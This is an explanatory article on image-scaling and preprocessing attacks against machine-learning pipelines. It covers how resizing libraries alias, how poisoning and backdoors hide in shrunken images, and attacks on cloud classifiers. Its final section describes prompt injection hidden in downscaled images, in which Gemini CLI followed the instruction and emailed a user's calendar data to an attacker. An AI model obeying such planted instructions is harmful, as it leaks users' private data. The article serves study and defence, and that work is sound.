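# Attacks hidden in the preprocessing of machine learning training data

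## What happens to data between inspection and training?

Before a machine learning model trains on a photograph, web page or sound recording, software has to turn the file into numbers. It decodes and shrinks photographs, and it strips the markup from web pages and splits the remaining text into units. Engineers call these automatic steps preprocessing, and their output is the model input. Nearly every step discards something or involves a choice between several reasonable methods, so the model input rarely matches exactly what a person saw when inspecting the file. The difference is usually harmless, but someone who knows the steps in advance can prepare a file that looks innocent to a reviewer but contains something different once preprocessed.

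In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao, Chen and colleagues demonstrated this for image resizing. They altered large pictures so that ordinary resizing software turned them into different pictures, which could mislead a trained model or corrupt the training data for a new one. Resizing is still by far the best-studied case.

Training data for large models comes mostly from the open web, where anyone can publish. Curators, the people and programs that select, filter or check training data, cannot examine all of it at every stage, so it matters which stage they examine.

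### The route of a photograph

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how one of the largest public image collections was built. The team's software searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for image links with captions. It downloaded the raw images and dropped very small files and very short captions. It then scored how well each remaining image matched its caption using CLIP, an OpenAI model. That filter removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion.

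People saw almost none of the images. The team inspected random samples and could hardly have done more, because one person looking at an image a second, without sleep, would need about 185 years to see the whole set. CLIP scored every image, but it is a neural network with a fixed input size, so it scored copies shrunk to that size.

The published dataset holds links and captions, so anyone who wants to train on it has to fetch the pictures again. A common tool for the job is img2dataset, which downloaded the 5.8 billion images in seven days on ten machines, according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page (PyPI, the Python Package Index, is the main public library of Python software). With its default settings the cat goes through these steps:

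- Decoding. A JPEG file stores a compressed description of the picture, and a decoder rebuilds from it a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value.
- Resizing. The tool shrinks the picture to fit a square of 256 by 256 pixels and fills the rest with a white border. It uses area scaling, in which each new pixel is the plain average of the block of pixels it replaces.
- Re-encoding. The tool compresses the small picture as a JPEG again, at quality 95 out of 100, and stores it.

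At training time another program decodes the stored copy and resizes or crops it again to the size the model accepts. It then rescales the pixel values, typically by dividing each by 255, subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. With the constants in *VLM-guided Grounding Expert for Generalised Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026), the model receives a red value of 255 as about 2.25 and a red value of 0 as about −2.12.

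Color conversion can also change pixel values. Some decoders, especially in specialized hardware, work in a format that separates brightness from color, and converting back to red, green and blue does not restore exactly the same values. *SysNoise* (2023) found that widely used libraries also differ in decoding itself, producing different pixels from the same JPEG, partly because some use faster, less exact calculations. These mismatches, together with others later in the pipeline, were not attacks, but they lowered the scores of image classifiers by up to 9.97% when a model was trained on one system and run on another.

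Newer models still resize images, though the details have changed. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) reports training on a billion web images, with resizing and cropping as the only image preprocessing in the first stage. The models in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) cut a large image into up to twelve tiles of 384 by 384 pixels and add a thumbnail, so they still receive a shrunken copy of the image.

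img2dataset can also compare each download with a hash, a short fingerprint of the original file, where the dataset supplies one. A match proves that the blog still serves the same file. It proves nothing about what that file looks like at 256 pixels.

### The route of a web page

The blog post around the picture is processed differently. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the steps. First, a text extractor removes the HTML markup and keeps what its rules identify as the text of the page. Filters then discard pages that come from blocklisted addresses, are too short or too long, are full of symbols, repetition or spam phrases, or are not in English. This cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Small classifiers then sorted the remaining documents by topic and quality. *JoyAI-LLM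 Flash* (2026) describes the same order at another laboratory, with a different extractor and a model that looks for prohibited content.

Many pipelines also clean the characters in the text. A program deletes stray control codes and leftover markup, and it may apply Unicode normalization, which converts characters that have several encodings to one standard form. The letter é, for example, can be encoded as a single character or as an e followed by a separate accent. Finally, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into the numbered units a language model reads.

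The choice of extractor alone makes a large difference to how much text remains after filtering. *AICC* (2025) used different extractors to prepare two web corpora, then applied identical filters to both. One ended up with 372 billion tokens and the other with 317 billion.

A person checking the blog post will probably open it in a browser, which applies the page's styling and runs its scripts. The automatic filters work on the extracted text, which is closer to the model's training input than the rendered page is, though it still has to be tokenized.

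### Two programs, one file

Security engineers knew about this kind of problem long before it appeared in machine learning. MITRE's *Interpretation Conflict* entry, in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, covers cases in which one product handles an input differently from another and acts on a false assumption about what the other is doing.

ZIP archives are a familiar example of files that two programs can read differently. An archive describes each of its contents twice, once beside the content itself and once in a central list. If the descriptions disagree, programs that rely on different ones may unpack different contents. *My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 ZIP readers and found that almost any two of them could disagree about some archive. A security gateway can therefore scan an email attachment, find nothing wrong and pass it on to a recipient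 whose software unpacks something else.

This problem arose in practice at the Python Package Index (PyPI). A popular installer, uv, unpacked some archives differently from other installers, which could have let an attacker slip files past both manual review and automated scanners. *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025), published by PyPI, reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw there. PyPI began to reject ambiguous archives, a change that seemed likely to disrupt few packages, since only eight of the 13,468 leading packages in the relevant format had such problems.

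*When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) applies the idea to office documents. In one example, a budget spreadsheet stores the number 1,000,000, and a formatting rule makes Excel display it in thousands. A human reviewer sees $1,000, but a widely used text extractor ignores the rule and outputs 1,000,000. The file contains no hidden text and no instruction to the model. Li tested already trained assistants reading uploaded files, so the results apply to training data only by analogy, but the mechanism is the same because the reviewer and the model still rely on different software.

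### What makes a step exploitable

An attacker can use a preprocessing step to get past a reviewer when three things are true of it.

An attack can hide in a preprocessing step only if the step discards or reinterprets information. Shrinking an image discards a lot of it. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) gives a small worked example in which only three of the nine pixels in a row affect the shrunken row. An attacker can control the result by changing those three pixels and leave the other six as they were in the original. The spreadsheet is an example of reinterpretation, because the number stays the same but its meaning changes.

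The attacker also has to be able to predict how the step will behave, and the standardization of machine learning software makes this easier. VGG19, a well-known image classifier, accepts only pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The three software frameworks that Quiring and colleagues examined offered five common scaling algorithms between them, and all three used the same one by default.

Finally, the attack works only if inspection happens before the step. MITRE's *CWE-180* describes the general mistake of validating data before converting it to its final form. In its example, a program that is supposed to open files in only one folder checks that an address begins with the folder's name, and then works out where the address leads. An address that enters the folder and immediately steps back out passes the check but leads elsewhere. The remedy is to convert the data first and then check the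 result.

A check made after a preprocessing step examines the result of whatever the attacker arranged. If shrinking turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog, a curator who opens the shrunken copy sees a dog, without needing to know how the trick worked or even that such a trick exists.

This advantage lasts only until the next step. Someone who browses the 256-pixel copies that img2dataset stores sees the images after one resizing but before another. A filter that does its own preprocessing may also process a different version of the image from the one the model receives. *VLM-guided Grounding Expert* describes a system in which two models receive differently resized copies of the same photograph, one with its shorter side scaled to about 800 pixels and the other with its total pixel count kept between 65,536 and 1,048,576. Inspecting one model's input therefore doesn't reliably show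 what the other receives. Even a late check can miss things that are faint, small or normal-looking.

### Attacks on training and attacks on finished models

Data poisoning means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. A spammer might slip advertisements labeled as ordinary mail into a spam filter's training data so that the filter later lets advertisements through.

A backdoor is behavior planted in a model that appears only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. In *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, Quiring and Rieck (2020) used a black square in the corner of a picture as the trigger. They added it to some training images and relabeled those images as one chosen class. The model learned to associate the square with that class and still classified pictures without the square about as well as before.

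Wrong labels can reveal such an attack, but in clean-label poisoning the altered examples keep their correct labels. Quiring and Rieck's example blends a faint image of a dog into many correctly labeled photographs of cats, so that a model trained on them classifies that particular dog as a cat. A careful reviewer might notice the dog at full size, but if it appears only after the photographs are shrunk, the original files contain very little sign of it.

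An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the attack around it. One defense shrinks each picture, enlarges it again, and compares how many pixels of each brightness the original and the result contain. Quiring and Rieck adjusted the hidden picture so that these counts roughly agreed, which made the test much less reliable. Success against attackers who are unaware of a defense is therefore fairly weak evidence that it works.

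All of these examples are attacks on training, and their effects stay in the model. The same preprocessing tricks also work against a finished model, but there they affect only the submitted file. For example, someone submits a picture that looks like a cat, the system shrinks it, and the model classifies it as a dog. Some attacks involve both stages. A backdoor needs altered data during training and the trigger in a later input, and an attacker may want to hide the trigger at either stage.

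### How these attacks differ from adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, a well-known kind of attack on image recognition, are inputs with changes too slight for a person to notice that make a trained model give a wrong answer. They exploit what the model has learned. *Decamouflage* (2020) points out that they depend on the particular neural network, and that an attacker who cannot see inside it still has to study its outputs over many rounds.

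An image-scaling attack alters an image so that it looks normal at full size but shows content chosen by the attacker after shrinking. It exploits the software that shrinks images before the model receives them. If a picture of a cat becomes a picture of a dog when shrunk, the model correctly answers "dog". For this reason, *Adversarial Preprocessing*, by Quiring and colleagues, notes that the attack would succeed even against a network that resisted adversarial examples perfectly. A person who looks at the model's input can see the dog, whereas an adversarial example made from the cat picture would still look like a cat. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) studies attacks that use weaknesses in the scaling and in the model together.

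The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the size of the shrunken image, but nothing about the model's parameters or its other training data. This suits poisoning, which happens before the model exists. Quiring and Rieck consider it plausible that an insider would know both details, and Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, add that many developers build on public networks whose input sizes anyone can look up. But a stranger who posts a picture on a blog, hoping that some unknown company will collect it, must guess the algorithm and the size, and quite possibly two of each, since the company may shrink the picture once for storage and again for training.

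## Why can a shrunken image look different from the original?

An attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm because algorithms differ in which original pixels they use. Some build the small picture from a few scattered pixels and ignore the rest. Engineers have studied the underlying problem since the days of the telegraph and know how to avoid it, but several widely used image libraries do so only if a programmer turns on the right setting.

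### Sampling and aliasing

Engineers treat a digital image as a signal that varies across space, much as a sound recording varies over time. Gradual changes, such as a clear sky that darkens toward the top, are low frequencies, and fine detail, such as fur or woven cloth, consists of high frequencies. Shrinking the image means sampling this signal again at fewer points.

Under the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, reconstructing a signal from samples requires a sampling rate of at least twice the signal's highest frequency. At a lower rate, several different signals fit the same samples, so the samples alone are not enough to identify the original.

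If a row of pixels alternates between black and white, the pattern repeats every two pixels. Its frequency is therefore half a cycle per pixel, and capturing it requires at least one sample per pixel. The original row just meets that requirement. A program that halves the row by keeping every second pixel takes only half a sample per pixel, so the stripes disappear. The new row is solid black if the program starts on a black pixel and solid white if it starts one pixel later.

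This is an example of aliasing, in which sampling a signal too sparsely to capture its detail produces false patterns. If the program instead averages each pair of neighboring pixels, every new pixel is mid-gray. The stripes are still gone, but the new row has the right overall brightness wherever the program starts. Averaging is a simple form of anti-aliasing, which smooths out fine detail before sampling to prevent false patterns.

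In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) demonstrated the effect on a drawing of concentric circles that become finer toward the edge. They shrank it from 200 pixels a side to 40. Keeping only every fifth pixel produced a grid of circles that were not in the original. With good anti-aliasing, the coarse circle in the middle survived and the fine ones around it faded to gray, because an image that small can't show them.

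### The moving window

The common scaling algorithms all move a weighted window across the image, as Quiring and colleagues describe it. For each new pixel, the program places the window over the corresponding spot in the original, multiplies each pixel under the window by a weight, and adds up the results.

The scaling ratio and the kernel width both affect the result. The scaling ratio is the original side length divided by the side length after downscaling, and it determines how far the window moves at each step. An image that shrinks from 1,000 pixels a side to 250 has a ratio of 4, so the window moves four pixels at a time. The kernel width is the number of original pixels along one axis that the algorithm combines into one new pixel. It applies in both directions, so a kernel width of 2 covers a two-by-two square of pixels.

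The algorithms differ in the width of the window and in the weights:

- Nearest-neighbor scaling has a width of 1. It copies the original pixel closest to the center of the window and ignores the rest.
- Bilinear scaling has a basic width of 2. The weight falls in a straight line from its peak at the center to zero one pixel away.
- Bicubic scaling has a basic width of 4. The weights follow a smooth curve that dips slightly below zero away from the center.
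- Lanczos scaling usually has a basic width of 6 or 8. It uses a cut-off version of a wave-shaped curve that would be the ideal filter if it could be infinitely wide. TensorFlow's developers warn that it can cause ringing, or faint ripples beside sharp edges.
- Area scaling gives every pixel in the window the same weight, and its width always equals the scaling ratio.

Programmers who implement bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos scaling must also choose whether the window keeps its basic width or widens in proportion to how much the image shrinks. According to signal processing theory, the window should widen, because a smaller image can hold only lower frequencies and the program has to smooth away more detail. But many libraries keep the width fixed.

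Parmar and colleagues calculated how stretching the window changes the weights. At a ratio of 2, a stretched bilinear window combines four pixels along each axis, with weights of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. At a ratio of 4, it combines eight. A fixed bilinear window combines only two pixels along each axis at any even ratio, each with a weight of 1/2.

At odd ratios, the center of the fixed window falls exactly on a pixel. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos curves are all zero at whole-pixel distances from the center, so the program gives every neighboring pixel a weight of zero and copies the central one. The result is the same as nearest-neighbor scaling, even if the programmer chose one of the more elaborate algorithms.

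When the striped row is shrunk at a ratio of 3, nearest-neighbor scaling takes every third pixel, and these still alternate between black and white. The small picture therefore shows full-contrast stripes that correspond to stripes three times as wide as the real ones. A fixed bilinear window gives the same result. Area scaling averages each block of three pixels, one or two of which are white. This leaves fainter false stripes that alternate between 85 and 170 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A stretched bilinear window makes the stripes fainter still, at about 113 and 142.

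Area scaling is a fairly weak form of anti-aliasing. Parmar and colleagues found that, on the drawing of circles, it produced less obvious false patterns than the fixed windows did, but significantly more obvious ones than stretched bilinear, bicubic or Lanczos scaling. It is better at resisting tampering, because equal weights leave no pixel with more influence than its neighbors.

### How few pixels can decide the result

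When the window is narrow and moves in long steps, it skips most of the image. In the nine-pixel row from *Adversarial Preprocessing*, the window is bilinear with a width of 2. The first new pixel is an equal mix of the third and fourth original pixels, and the second is a copy of the seventh.

Quiring and colleagues identify this as the root cause of image-scaling attacks, and they give an upper limit for the share of pixels that count:

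share of pixels used ≤ (horizontal kernel width × vertical kernel width) ÷ (horizontal scaling ratio × vertical scaling ratio)

Nearest-neighbor scaling at a ratio of 4 in both directions uses at most (1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4), or 1/16, of the original image's pixels. At the same ratio, bilinear scaling with a fixed width of 2 uses at most (2 × 2) ÷ (4 × 4), or 1/4. At a ratio of 10, nearest-neighbor scaling uses at most 1/100. A square photograph of 2,240 pixels a side contains just over five million pixels, but if a program uses nearest-neighbor scaling to shrink it to VGG19's input size of 224 pixels a side, about 50,000 of them determine everything the model receives.

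Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured this directly. He turned on one pixel at a time in a blank 100-by-100 image and recorded how much each affected a single pixel of a 5-by-5 copy. Without anti-aliasing, only four original pixels had any effect, and each contributed a quarter of its brightness. The new pixel stands for 400 original pixels, so only 1/100 of them affected it, as the formula predicts for bilinear scaling at a ratio of 20. With anti-aliasing, pixels across a much wider area contributed, each with only a small effect.

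The formula gives the maximum share of pixels that can affect the result, and the true share can be much lower. For a fixed bicubic window of width 4 and a ratio of 3, the formula gives a limit above one. But Parmar and colleagues calculate that the window copies a single pixel at this ratio because 3 is odd, so only one pixel in nine has any effect. An algorithm can therefore ignore part of the image even when its kernel is wider than the ratio. Quiring and colleagues look for pixels with high weights, since a pixel with a weight close to zero hardly limits what an attacker can do.

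The person who supplies the image influences the scaling ratio through the image's size. If the kernel width stays the same, doubling the image's height and width doubles the ratio in both directions and cuts the share of pixels used to a quarter. The kernel width depends on the software of whoever shrinks the image.

Quiring and colleagues illustrated the effects of scaling ratio and kernel width with pictures altered to turn into an image of a cat when shrunk. With a kernel width of 1 and a ratio of 4, the cat was invisible at full size. At a ratio of 1.3, the full-size picture was a visible mixture of the cat and the original scene, and at a ratio of 1, nothing could be hidden. With the ratio held at 4, the cat began to show at a kernel width of 2, and the attack failed at a width of 4 because hiding the cat would have required changing every pixel.

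Stretching the window removes the advantage of a large picture. If a bilinear window is always twice as wide as the ratio, the ratio cancels out of the formula and the limit is 4 at every size. When the limit is above one, the windows overlap and the program uses pixels more than once. Altering a pixel to control one part of the small image then changes the neighboring parts too, and the attacker has to compensate for that elsewhere.

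Quiring and colleagues describe the attack in signal-processing terms as targeted aliasing. Ordinary aliasing accidentally turns fine detail into a false pattern. An attacker adds fine detail at exactly the points the program will sample, so that the false pattern is a picture the attacker chose.

### Which libraries stretch the window

To find out which software was exposed, Quiring and colleagues read the source code of the image libraries used by three machine learning frameworks. Caffe used OpenCV, PyTorch used Pillow, and TensorFlow used its own library, tf.image. The table gives the kernel widths in the versions they examined.

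| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | tf.image 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2 × ratio |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4 × ratio |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6 × ratio |
| Area | ratio | ratio | ratio |

The three frameworks all used bilinear scaling by default, but it did not work the same way in each. When shrinking a photograph to a tenth of its width and height, OpenCV and TensorFlow combined at most four original pixels into each new one, while Pillow combined about 400.

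Pillow once worked the same way as the others. According to its *2.7.0* release notes, its bilinear and bicubic algorithms used fixed blocks of 2 by 2 and 4 by 4 pixels. The developers found the results unsatisfactory for downscaling, not much better than nearest-neighbor, and switched to windows that stretch. They warned that this could be slower because the program now had to take every original pixel into account. The older method's main advantage is speed, and Pillow's *Concepts* page still rates nearest-neighbor as the fastest of its filters and Lanczos, the best for downscaling, as the slowest.

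Defaults have changed since the 2020 comparison, in some libraries more than in others. According to current documentation, the following defaults apply when a programmer calls the standard resizing function without changing its settings.

| Library | Default algorithm | Anti-aliasing by default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | bilinear | no |
| TensorFlow (tf.image and Keras) | bilinear | no |
| Pillow | bicubic | yes, for most images |
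| torchvision | bilinear | yes, since version 0.17 |

OpenCV has changed the least. Its *Geometric Image Transformations* page recommends area scaling for shrinking an image, but the resize function still defaults to bilinear scaling and has no separate anti-aliasing option. Parmar and colleagues found aliasing in version 4.5.5, as Quiring and colleagues' analysis would predict.

TensorFlow now has an anti-aliasing option, which enlarges the window when an image shrinks. It is off by default in both TensorFlow's own resizing function and the one in Keras, a popular interface for building models. Area scaling in tf.image smooths the image whether the option is on or off.

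When a program called Pillow 6.0 directly, it used nearest-neighbor scaling by default, the algorithm most exposed to attack. Pillow's *7.0.0 (2020-01-02)* (2020) release notes record a change to bicubic. Pillow still always uses nearest-neighbor scaling to shrink pure black-and-white images and images that store their colors as numbers in a palette, as GIFs do. Averaging two palette numbers would give the number of some unrelated color. Many programs avoid the problem by converting the picture to full color first.

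The resizing function in torchvision, PyTorch's companion library for images, accepts both Pillow images and tensors, the grids of numbers on which models operate. Until version 0.17, its default setting smoothed Pillow images but not tensors, according to PyTorch's *Resize* page. A team that rearranged its code to convert images into tensors before resizing could therefore lose this smoothing, called anti-aliasing, without changing any resizing option. The developers changed the default so that both kinds of input would be treated the same way.

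This matters for newer models that accept images as well as text. Many developers load such models through software from the company Hugging Face, which uses a component called an image processor to prepare each picture. Hugging Face's *Image Processor* page lists torchvision as the default basis for these components. That is reassuring, but a particular model's processor may have its own resizing settings. Anyone who wants to know what the model received has to check those settings and the version of the library.

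Switching libraries can also remove the protection. Lohn pointed out in 2020 that a programmer had written an alternative version of torchvision that used OpenCV because it was faster, and that this version had OpenCV's weakness by default. He also found that scikit-image, another common Python library, already had anti-aliasing on by default, which shows that fast defaults are not inevitable.

### What goes wrong without an attacker

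Aliasing causes problems even when nobody has tampered with the images. Parmar and colleagues studied it because the scores researchers got for their image generators depended on which resizing software they used.

The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A trained classifier called Inception converts each real and generated image into a list of features, and FID compares the average and spread of the features in the two collections. Lower scores are better, and two identical collections score 0. Inception accepts images of 299 by 299 pixels, so researchers have to resize the images first.

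Parmar and colleagues began with a test in which nothing should have differed. They took a set of face photographs of 1,024 pixels a side, shrank them to 299 with Pillow's bicubic algorithm, and compared them with the very same photographs shrunk in other ways. Pillow's bilinear algorithm, which also stretches its window, gave an FID of 0.64. The fixed bilinear windows in TensorFlow and PyTorch gave 4.34 and 4.36, and nearest-neighbor scaling gave 7.43. (The PyTorch function in this test was a lower-level one that did not go through Pillow.)

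These differences are large for the field, where the scores of competing image generators typically differed by less than 1 point on these photographs. StyleGAN2, a leading generator at the time, scored 2.98 against real photographs when Pillow's bicubic algorithm had shrunk both sets. By this measure, two copies of the same photographs shrunk by different libraries differed more than artificial faces differed from real ones.

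The error carried over into evaluations. Research groups often publish ready-made features for the real photographs, and other groups then compute features for their own generated images with whatever library they have. The team imitated this by resizing the photographs with Pillow's bicubic algorithm and the generated faces with TensorFlow's or PyTorch's fixed bilinear window. StyleGAN2's score rose from 2.98 to 7.45, although the generator had not changed.

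Using the same poor algorithm on both sets of images makes the scores comparable, but it can also make a generator look better than it does with proper smoothing. The score then fell to 2.75 with either fixed bilinear window and to 2.68 with nearest-neighbor scaling (lower is better). The same thing happened with paintings of faces and with photographs of cats and dogs. Parmar and colleagues take this to mean that anti-aliasing makes the measurement more sensitive to real differences between the two sets. Whether the resizing includes smoothing can also change which model scores best, as they found when comparing several generators and several stages in the training of one.

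Researchers often shrink a whole dataset before training to save time. Parmar and colleagues tested how the resizing method affects a generator trained on the shrunken images. They shrank face photographs from 1,024 pixels to 256 in four ways, trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version, and used the same smoothed resizing method when scoring every generator. The average FID was 6.21 for generators trained on Pillow's bicubic copies, 5.13 for the PyTorch copies, 5.08 for the TensorFlow copies, and 4.82 for the nearest-neighbor copies.

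Parmar and colleagues compared each generator's output with photographs shrunk in the same way as its training set, so each generator had a different target. The one trained on the roughest copies came closest to its target, but that does not make it the best generator. The team suggests that smoothed copies are harder to imitate because they retain more of the original information. Unsmoothed copies contain visible artifacts, which a generator trained on them also learns to reproduce. The team did not test this explanation separately, but the experiment shows that the choice of resizing function changes the training data enough to affect the finished model.

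These effects occurred in ordinary pictures, where fine detail falls on the sampled pixels only by chance. Parmar and colleagues briefly mention image-scaling attacks as the worst case.

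## How do image-scaling attacks work, and which systems have they fooled?

An image-scaling attack starts from two pictures, a large one for people to see and a small one for the model to receive. *Seeing is Not Believing* calls them the source image and the target image. The attacker alters the source image so that it still looks like the original at full size but matches the target when downscaled.

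The difficulty is in making one image that looks like a sheep at full size and like a wolf when shrunk. Either goal is trivial alone, since an unaltered photograph of a sheep meets the first and an enlarged photograph of a wolf meets the second.

### The attack as an optimization problem

Quiring and colleagues put both goals into one line:

minimize ‖Δ‖₂² subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

- S is the source image, written as a grid of brightness values, and T is the smaller target image.
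- Δ (delta) is the change the attacker makes, with one number for every value in the source. S + Δ is therefore the altered picture.
- ‖Δ‖₂² measures the size of that change. It is the sum of the squares of all the numbers in Δ. Squaring makes large changes expensive, so changing one pixel by 100 costs as much as changing a hundred pixels by 10.
- scale( ) is the downscaling that the victim's software performs.
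- ‖ … ‖∞ is the largest difference at any single pixel, here between the shrunken picture and the target.
- ε (epsilon) is the tolerance, the largest such difference the attacker will accept.

The altered values also have to stay within the range that an image file can store, usually 0 to 255.

Matching the target is a strict condition, so every solution shrinks to the hidden picture, within the tolerance. Likeness to the source isn't guaranteed, because the smallest change that meets the condition may still be large enough for anyone to see.

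The size of the change an attacker must make to the source image depends mainly on the share of its pixels that the scaling algorithm uses. Suppose the source is an even gray with a brightness of 128, the target is a much darker 28, and the scaling ratio is 4, so that each new pixel replaces a block of 16. Nearest-neighbor scaling copies one pixel from each block. The attacker darkens that pixel by 100, a squared change of 10,000, and the average brightness of the block falls only to about 122. Area scaling averages all 16 pixels. The smallest total squared change that brings their average down to 28 is 160,000 per block, which comes from darkening every pixel by 100. The full-size picture then looks like the target.

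*Seeing is Not Believing* also describes a weaker form of the attack, in which the attacker chooses only the target and makes the full-size picture as different from it as possible. Quiring and colleagues exclude this form because the full-size pictures are meaningless and easy to detect.

### What the attacker has to know

The formula includes scale( ) but not the model, so the attacker needs to know only the scaling algorithm and the size of the scaled-down image. Both are fairly easy to guess because developers tend to reuse existing models and keep the default settings.

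*Seeing is Not Believing* lists nine image models that were popular at the time. They used only five input sizes, and four of the models took pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The chipmaker NVIDIA offered sample models for self-driving cars that accepted pictures of 200 by 66 pixels, but the cameras it recommended produced sizes from 320 by 240 to 1,928 by 1,208. None of the cameras matched the models' input size, so a developer who combined them had to resize the pictures.

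Companies that offer image recognition over the internet don't usually publish these details. But they probably use the same public libraries as everyone else, so an outsider has fairly few possibilities to consider.

### From a sheep picture to four cloud services

The attack first appeared in December 2017 in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a preprint by Xiao, Li and colleagues. They were concerned that developers did not take data poisoning very seriously, since many believed that a person could catch a mislabeled picture by looking at it.

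To show otherwise, the team prepared pictures of sheep for GoogleNet, an image classifier that takes 224-by-224-pixel input. The pictures were three times that length in one direction, and a sample program from the Caffe framework shrank them to fit. Caffe used OpenCV's bilinear scaling, which copies only every third pixel at this ratio, so two-thirds of each picture had no effect on what the model received. GoogleNet labeled one sheep picture a white wolf and another a lynx. The team did something similar with handwritten digits.

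At that point, Xiao and colleagues were still working on software to produce such pictures automatically. They also suggested bicubic scaling as a less vulnerable choice, which was poor advice for those libraries. In *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), Xiao and a partly new team automated the attack and defeated bicubic scaling as well.

The automated version hid an image of a wolf in an image of a sheep under nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling, which included all the default algorithms in Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, the forerunner of PyTorch. The team had not verified the attack on area or Lanczos scaling, and warned that an algorithm isn't necessarily safe just because the automated method failed on it. The tests all used the same two images, so they show that the attack can work under each of the three algorithms, but not how often it succeeds.

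In its next, much larger test, the team hid the same picture of a sheep in 935 pictures from 17 categories, none of them sheep or anything similar. It sent the results to commercial image-recognition services run by Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun, Alibaba's cloud business. None of these companies disclosed how it resized images, so the team had first inferred the settings. It concluded that all four used OpenCV, three with bilinear scaling and one with bicubic, and that they shrank pictures to 224, 227 or 256 pixels a side.

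Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident answer for all 935 pictures. Azure's answers were harder to score because it returned captions and lists of tags. It tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9.

These figures show that hiding the settings gave little protection. The team measured only the services' answers, not how many of the 935 pictures would have fooled a person.

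The team reported the problem to all four companies before publishing. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and were working on fixes when the paper appeared. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions.

Image-scaling attacks also affected systems other than image classifiers. Web browsers rescale pictures when a page specifies a different size, and the team found that this could reveal the hidden picture to a viewer. *Scaling Camouflage*, a journal paper on the same kind of attack, reports success against YOLO-v3, a program that locates and names objects in a picture.

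### What makes the attack fail

*Seeing is Not Believing* reports that a small scaling ratio or extreme brightness can defeat the attack. The worst case is hiding an all-black target in an all-white source, because even if a solution exists, a viewer will notice dark dots scattered across the white.

Other preprocessing can also disrupt the attack if it comes before the downscaling. Cropping changes which pixels the scaling algorithm samples, so the attacker has to know exactly which region the software will keep. Blurring, sharpening and color conversion change the pixel values. After such a filter, the hidden picture may still appear under nearest-neighbor scaling, with the filter's effect visible, but it probably won't appear as intended under bilinear or bicubic scaling. Rotating the image by an arbitrary angle is likely to break the attack, but mirroring it may not.

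An attacker can often allow for these steps in advance if they are reversible, but has to find out about each one first.

img2dataset resizes images before training, so cropping them during training comes too late to disrupt an attack on that first resizing. The tool's default area scaling is a much better obstacle.

### How often people notice

Quiring and colleagues tested the two goals separately. They took 600 source photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled pictures, and paired each at random with a target image from a different class. They divided scaling ratios from 2 to 10 into five ranges, with 120 photographs in each. The team attacked nearest-neighbor, bilinear and bicubic scaling in OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow.

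To check the hidden picture, they ran the shrunken images through the classifier VGG19. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier's top five predictions matched those for the target image. The attack worked against every scaling algorithm in every library, though the success rate was lower, at 87%, for Pillow's bilinear version, where some pairs of images had no solution.

Pillow's wide windows therefore did little to stop an attacker from controlling the shrunken image. The difference appeared in the full-size images, which the team showed to 36 people with various professional backgrounds. Each participant looked at three altered pictures from each range of ratios and said whether they could see the source class, the hidden target class or an unrelated class. The attack counted as successful only if the participant chose only the source class.

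With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most of the altered pictures once the scaling ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, they spotted the hidden picture every time. Pillow's nearest-neighbor scaling lacked this protection because its window doesn't widen with the ratio. A numerical comparison of the source and altered pictures across the whole set of 600 showed the same trend, which makes the small number of participants less of a concern.

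Many ordinary photographs exceed a scaling ratio of 5. For a model that accepts images 224 pixels on a side, that ratio corresponds to a picture 1,120 pixels on a side.

The study's results may not apply exactly to people who check training data. Its participants looked at a few pictures with a specific question in mind, and a curator working through thousands would probably be less attentive. But participants who saw strange specks and recognized only the source image still counted as fooled, so someone trained to look for specks might do better.

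### Hidden instructions for chatbots

By 2025 many AI products were using vision-language models, which accept pictures together with text and answer in words. Attackers can now make the shrunken picture contain a written instruction instead of a wolf, and the model may follow it as if it came from the user. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The best-known demonstration is *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security consulting firm Trail of Bits. In its main example, a user gives a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool for its Gemini models. The software shrinks the picture, and a written instruction appears in the smaller copy. The model follows the instruction and emails data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. The user never sees the smaller copy because the tool shows no preview. The firm notes that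 newer models are less likely to require a fixed image size, but that the software around them may still shrink large uploads.

Trail of Bits also reports successful attacks on Gemini's web and programming interfaces, Vertex AI Studio (Google's platform for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI product. Vertex AI Studio did display the uploaded picture, but at full size, so the user saw the harmless version. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so its report doesn't establish how reliably the attacks work.

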